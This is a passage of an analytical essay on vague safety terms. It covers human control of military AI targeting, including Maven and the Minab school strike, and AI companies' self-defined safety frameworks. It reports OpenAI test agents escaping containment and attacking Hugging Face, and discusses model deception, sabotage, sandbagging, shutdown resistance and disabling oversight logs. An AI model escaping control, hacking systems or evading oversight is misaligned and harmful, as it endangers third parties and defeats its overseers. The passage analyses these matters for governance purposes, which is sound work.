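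This improves on counting humans in the loop, but it leaves two difficulties. Commanders, governments and lawyers may disagree about which reasons are relevant. The account also does not specify how reliably a system must respond to those reasons, so it is unclear whether an officer who would notice eight schools out of ten provides meaningful control. An army could at least measure her performance by planting false targets in exercises, as researchers have done with doctors and programmers.

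### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported that Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One person approving those targets in turn would have had under 87 seconds for each. That is very little time to decide whether a building is still a barracks, though much longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim.

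The figure does not describe how anyone worked. Several teams presumably approved targets at the same time, and 20 teams, for example, would have had about 29 minutes for each target. Military planners also prepare lists of fixed sites long before a war. If analysts had already vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets, the 20 teams could have spent well over two hours on each new one. Several "targets" may also be parts of one base that an officer considered together, and "helped strike" could cover anything from suggesting a target to scheduling an aircraft.

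However, earlier vetting saves time only while it remains accurate. A team that approves a site in a minute because a colleague studied it three years ago assumes nothing has changed since. The Pentagon has not published the figures needed to judge whether people controlled these strikes: how many people approved targets, how long they took, how old their information was and how many suggestions they rejected.

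### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. The US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

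The fullest account of the causes of the strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The headline overstates the findings, which list too much reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.

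Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

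These accounts are compatible. Software can recommend a school as a target and a person can approve it, but her approval doesn't show that she had any means of knowing what the building was. If she saw only old images of a military site, Article 36's information requirement was not met. Tracking would have failed too, because the strike did not respond to the presence of children. It could also have failed without AI, if an analyst had copied the site from an old list. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, in which a person remains part of the process.

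The public record still does not show who approved the strike, what that person saw, how long the approval took or whether the site would have been on the list without Maven. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members. The Pentagon had released no findings by late November. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The added AI may well catch an outdated image that a tired officer would miss, but that would not show that the officer has more control.

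### The UN talks in 2026

A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for about a decade. By the end of 2025 its draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), no longer used "meaningful". It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American "judgement" with the campaigners' "control". Britain uses the same qualifier in its phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* criticised for lacking detail.

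The draft's measures were more specific than the phrase suggests. Under the draft, states should limit a weapon's autonomous attacks by type of target, duration, area and number. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and make sure they can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. The table compares the draft with the two older texts.

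| Question | Article 36 (2013) | US directive | UN draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people control or judge? | Each individual attack | The use of force | The weapon's use and effects |
| Must an operator start each attack? | Yes | No | No |
| What must people understand? | The target area, the reason for the target and the weapon's effects | The system's functions, capabilities and limits | The weapon's capabilities, limits and expected effects |
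| What limits its operation? | No further attacks that need fresh consideration | The time and area the commander intends | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks |

The commander with the Harpy could satisfy the UN draft by limiting the patrol to a small enough area and a short enough time. The draft therefore gave up Article 36's demand that a person start each attack, but it set limits that engineers could build into a weapon and inspectors could check.

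Some governments objected even to this. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Good faith describes the commander's state of mind, so a commander who sincerely trusted a faulty system might meet that standard. According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation wanted to keep "human control" because it helps determine who is legally responsible for a war crime.

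In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph on human judgement and control with all its measures. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule, included in an earlier draft, limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Such objects stay military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon.

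The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch thought the report failed to reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the word "capable" could make this description cover sensors and computers in a wider network merely because they might contribute to an attack.

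On the last day of the session, the chair explained the phrase "specific group of targets". Military staff may identify a particular formation themselves, or they may give the weapon a category and let it choose targets within it, and the chair treated these as different cases. A Harpy that hunts for any radar along a coast is therefore clearly an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it could join the consensus on the understanding that "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

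The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. The 128 member states act by consensus, so any one can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war covers these weapons.

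In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. At about two in the morning of 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the result a setback, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward".

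The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Supporters of a treaty still use the phrase, but it was missing from the draft that governments took into their final year of talks.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a supplier could limit the military's use of its AI by contract. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

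Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. It did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and it accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude in the ways Anthropic feared, that the law and its own policies already governed such matters, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. The two failed to agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The armed forces nevertheless continued to use Claude during the war with Iran.

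The Pentagon's argument about authority is serious. A commander cannot easily plan around software whose maker might object in the middle of a war, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. However, "any lawful purpose" does not guarantee that humans will have any particular role. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after a review, but the Pentagon can waive the review or rewrite the directive. Anthropic was asking for a limit that would still apply if the directive changed.

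OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which reportedly provides that its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control is required. The clause's effect depends on which rules require that control. If the only relevant text is the directive, which calls for "appropriate" judgement, the clause may add very little to the Pentagon's existing prohibitions.

Anthropic's limit was firmer but narrow, because it covered only fully autonomous weapons. Maven is not fully autonomous as long as a person approves each target it suggests, even if that person has 87 seconds to decide and is working from old images. The dispute therefore concerned weapons that the Pentagon said it did not intend to build with Claude. Neither company's reported terms addressed how carefully people should review the targets that AI was already helping to find.

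### What the phrase has changed

Vagueness clearly helped "meaningful human control" to spread. Governments that disagreed about autonomous weapons could all endorse it, particularly once they had dropped the reference to individual attacks. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the older term "human control" was at least as vague. Adding "meaningful" let campaigners respond to every official promise of human control by asking whether that control would be meaningful. This had some success in Britain. Article 36's *UK government* reported that the government later acknowledged that agreeing on working definitions, including one of "human control", was "an essential first step".

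The same vagueness became a weakness when delegates began to draft obligations. In 2014 they could praise the phrase without giving up any weapons, but a limit on how long a munition may search for targets could affect weapons that armies already own. UNIDIR noted at the time that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards. By September 2026, UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, was listing a side event at the talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

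There is little public evidence that the phrase has changed what armed forces do. The American directive and the British promise of human control both came before it. UNIDIR cited the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that few countries had deployed weapons like the Harpy, although the technology was fairly accessible. That suggests some restraint, but Scharre was writing in 2014, when the phrase was about a year old and could hardly have caused it.

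Outsiders would also find it difficult to see a change in practice. Article 36 complained in 2013 that Britain kept both its legal reviews of new weapons and its rules of engagement confidential, so the condition that outsiders can see breaches is not met. The Pentagon must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the American definition, a system that suggests targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon need not include in those reports how anyone reviewed Maven's thousand targets.

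## Safety terms that AI companies define for themselves

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer could do with Claude. Anthropic's safety framework largely determines what the company itself may build and release. In these frameworks, AI companies state which severe risks they test for and what they will do at each risk level. The frameworks consist mostly of if-then promises. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company will add safeguards before releasing it. Because the company writes the promise, it also decides what counts as "help" and which safeguards are sufficient.

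Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. They agreed to name the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no government could fine it for breaking the promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with frameworks, all of them among the 20 that made the promise.

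### How the promises became partly binding

California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

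SB 53 sets the threshold of harm for a "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not specify how likely such an incident must be for the risk to be unacceptable. One developer could accept a yearly chance of one in a thousand and another one in a million, and both would comply if they published their thresholds and kept to them.

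The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves a similar gap. Providers of the most advanced models have binding duties under the AI Act, and can sign the voluntary code to help show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, justify them, and proceed only if a model meets them. The Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, the Commission also takes commitments in the code into account when it sets a fine.

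At these companies, a few people decide what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a standard that its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised to make stricter in practice. The Decoder reported that an internal advisory group judges whether safeguards meet this standard, but management makes the final decision. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still found it very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes for resting on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

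Companies have also begun to separate their legal compliance documents from their voluntary ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that matches its practices to SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Separating the documents is sensible because the laws use different definitions, but a critic now has to establish which document a company violated. If the stricter promise is only in the voluntary document, breaking it may not violate the duty under SB 53 to follow the published framework.

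### One threshold in three frameworks

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people without expert training make biological or chemical weapons. The table compares the current wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a set of "tracked" levels in some areas of risk. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework.

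| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | Enough to help them "significantly" | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
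| What they could do | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause harm in the company's reference scenarios |

Suppose 100 novices try a set of laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, and another 100 try them with a new model. Five people in the first group succeed and nine in the second. The model has nearly doubled the success rate, but it has added only four percentage points, and in groups this small the difference could easily be chance. OpenAI's wording does not specify how many points would be meaningful. Applying Google DeepMind's requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm each could do. The three companies could reach different verdicts on the same experiment even if each applied its own wording correctly.

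The comparison group matters just as much. If its members could use a rival's latest model, perhaps eight would succeed, and the new model would seem to add almost nothing. Each new model would then look safer as the models already on the market became more dangerous. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its separate threshold on novel weapons, but it states no baseline for the threshold in the table.

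In a post explaining its February 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI has done the same in cybersecurity, and when it tested its Astra model in August 2026, it could not rule out its highest level, "critical".

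In these cases, the companies treated a threshold as crossed when they could not show otherwise. This rule is stricter than the thresholds as written, and easier to apply. But Anthropic did not follow it for its threshold on AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the decision took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage as an extra precaution.

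Anthropic then reworded that research threshold twice in five months. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the former. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement, because two years of ninefold growth multiply. In July it added that a constant rate of progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect runaway acceleration, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold by this route. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times their cost would cross it by another.)

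### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy included a commitment to pause development. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry recommendations unilaterally.

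Anthropic's main reason was competition. It thought that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and it would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that making unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also thought that some of the security it would need against the most capable states was impossible without government help.

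Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. It will wait if it has a clear lead over its rivals and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if every rival with a comparably powerful model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, when a promise to delay would be hardest to keep. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that rivals impose anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must both approve.

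According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. However, the policy had always allowed amendments, and earlier versions warned that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic probably did not breach the text. But a promise to pause does little if it stops applying as soon as a competitor refuses to pause.

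Anthropic changed the promise openly. It said it could instead have kept the old wording and defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. That would have been harder for outsiders to notice and would have let "acceptable" mean whatever the company had managed to do. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025. It said it might release a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

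The revisions also made some of Anthropic's duties harder to check. Its first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The same revision dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety margin that it could not measure reliably. By 2026 it had replaced lists of future safeguards with a duty to make "a strong argument" that the risk was contained. Anthropic had reasons for each change, but experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong, which makes this duty harder to check than a testing deadline. Kaplow expected open-ended terms to become more like rules as cases accumulate, but here experience led Anthropic to make a rule more open-ended.

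### Reading Commitment 8

Regulators can narrow such terms by interpreting them, as the European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 of the EU code does for the duty to say who manages severe risks. The report focuses on Measure 8.1, which sets out the four responsibilities, because that measure most needed clarification. A hypothetical case shows how the report's method can turn wording, context and purpose into a checklist.

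Suppose a company makes its head of research responsible both for managing a model's risks and for monitoring whether that work is good enough. The code's context suggests that this is not allowed, although its wording alone may permit it, since one person can hold both of the responsibilities it names. Measure 8.2 requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for each responsibility, and Measure 8.3 calls for a balanced approach to risk, which is difficult for someone who also wants to launch the model. The code also presumes that a company complies if, among other things, the person who monitors risk does not run research or product development. Finally, monitoring is meant to catch mistakes made by the person managing the risks. Proportionality might excuse a very small company, but few companies of that size build the most advanced models.

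A checklist could therefore include the question of whether the person who monitors a risk also runs research or product development. An outsider could answer it from an organisation chart, and signatories must describe in their frameworks how they allocate these responsibilities. METR (2025) offers a free template with sections on defining responsibilities and accepting risk.

Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a say in both whether to launch a model and what the rules on launching it mean. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, receives reports of possible breaches, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". To limit this conflict of interest, the policy lets staff report breaches to another executive and lets a board member receive reports about the officer. An outside firm also reviews compliance about once a year,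 but it checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether they work.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" clause

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's framework does not allow the company to release a high-risk model without safeguards. OpenAI said it had trained the model for safety, monitored its use automatically and limited access to its most advanced abilities.

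The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required more safeguards than these. It said that a model with high cybersecurity risk also needed safeguards against its own misbehavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place, and alleged a breach of SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model both posed a high cybersecurity risk and could work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model.

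The three methods in the Commitment 8 report lead to mixed results here. The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's interpretation, because it linked the safeguards to the cybersecurity level without clearly stating a second condition. The framework's purpose partly supports OpenAI's interpretation, since a model that soon needs human help has fewer chances to carry out sabotage. But OpenAI had to judge the model's independence itself, so its interpretation added a second uncertain threshold to the first.

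The timing counts against OpenAI, because it could have amended its framework before the launch and given its reasons. If OpenAI can settle an ambiguity in its framework when it publishes the report accompanying a release, the framework restricts that release very little. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, because that party could have made it clearer. But SB 53 excuses statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a court could prefer the Midas Project's reading and still accept that OpenAI had not misled anyone.

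### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a different failure. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

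The state is suing under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of other incidents. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

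If the suit succeeds, it could make companies' own definitions more enforceable. California argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. A court can decide this without first setting a general safety standard for AI. But this approach also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. A cautious lawyer would choose "we monitor our agents robustly" over "we review every agent's log within an hour" because the specific claim is much easier to disprove.

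OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for high-risk models before deployment, and for critical-risk models during development as well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models still in testing. Even a strict definition of "sufficient safeguards" would do little to stop an attack like this if it applied mainly at launch.

### "Appropriate" oversight of the model itself

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, and which Anthropic uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine "appropriate" human oversight during the current stage of AI development, because Claude may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

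The constitution partly defines the word. When the people Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic bases this on its legal responsibility for the model and does not claim special wisdom. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it finds seriously wrong. It should not lie, sabotage a task, secretly do worse work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. Control is not appropriate if it is held by thieves who stole the model or by a group inside Anthropic that bypasses the official processes. Claude should then stop helping, but still without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown.

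A harder case would be an engineer asking Claude to switch off the logs for an experiment because storage is expensive. The engineer may have the authority to ask, but other people use those logs to check what Claude does. Claude would have to work out whether the request was an ordinary way to save money or a way to avoid the company's oversight, and its best option would probably be to ask someone else at Anthropic.

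"Effective" oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a person is able to oversee a system, whereas "appropriate" oversight in Anthropic's constitution concerns whether the model leaves that person free to do so. A model could therefore follow the constitution perfectly even if its overseer approved everything without reading it. The constitution also makes Anthropic the judge of its own legitimacy in most cases, although no outside body can yet take over that role.

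### Who holds companies to their words

Public scorecards compare companies' promises and practices. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, no company scored higher than C+. Scorecards help outsiders see breaches, which is the first condition for social enforcement, but they depend heavily on what companies disclose. There is little sign that customers choose a model by its developer's grade.

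In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without timely safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and had earlier called the release "experimental". The dispute was therefore partly about whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release. Google had published the missing report before the letter appeared, so the letter could influence only later launches.

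Staff know more than either group. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, to protect people who report breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. But employees still depend on the company for their jobs. The Associated Press reported that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. One said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

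Both companies have since given outsiders more access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October and compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. The table compares these agreements with the outside reviews of risk reports that Anthropic's policy provides for.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
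|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | No confidential information, such as a model's design, cost or size |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to employees' | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

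The limits are reasonable in principle, since a report that revealed how to steal a model would be dangerous. But "confidential" is another term that the company will often interpret first. Anthropic's policy usefully requires reviewers of its risk reports to say whether the redactions affect their disagreements with the company, so readers can learn that something important is missing even if they cannot learn what. But Anthropic has to commission such a review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public report is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Delays matter too. If a company replaces its models every four months, a two-month delay means that the public receives a warning about a model halfway through its period of use.

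Evaluators under contract to AI companies have less power than bank examiners. A regulator can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot dismiss it. A contracted evaluator can publish criticism but cannot stop a launch, and it needs the company's goodwill to keep its access. It can still find out whether staff follow the company's framework, which outsiders cannot learn from reading the text.

Pressure has changed some of what AI companies do. Anthropic says its framework led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which it activated in May 2025, and readers of the framework got the company to clarify the research threshold. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed several safety practices and began to rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Critics were probably not the only cause, because OpenAI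 also faced a hacked company, state investigators and a new model that might have reached its critical level. A coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Critics have had less success when keeping a promise would have delayed a product. Anthropic did not restore its general commitment to pause, and OpenAI responded to the Midas Project by defending its interpretation. The new evaluators could be more persuasive because they can compare a company's interpretation with what its staff understood before the launch. This would require the company to record its interpretation before it knew the test results, just as an auditor would ask it to set a pass mark in advance.
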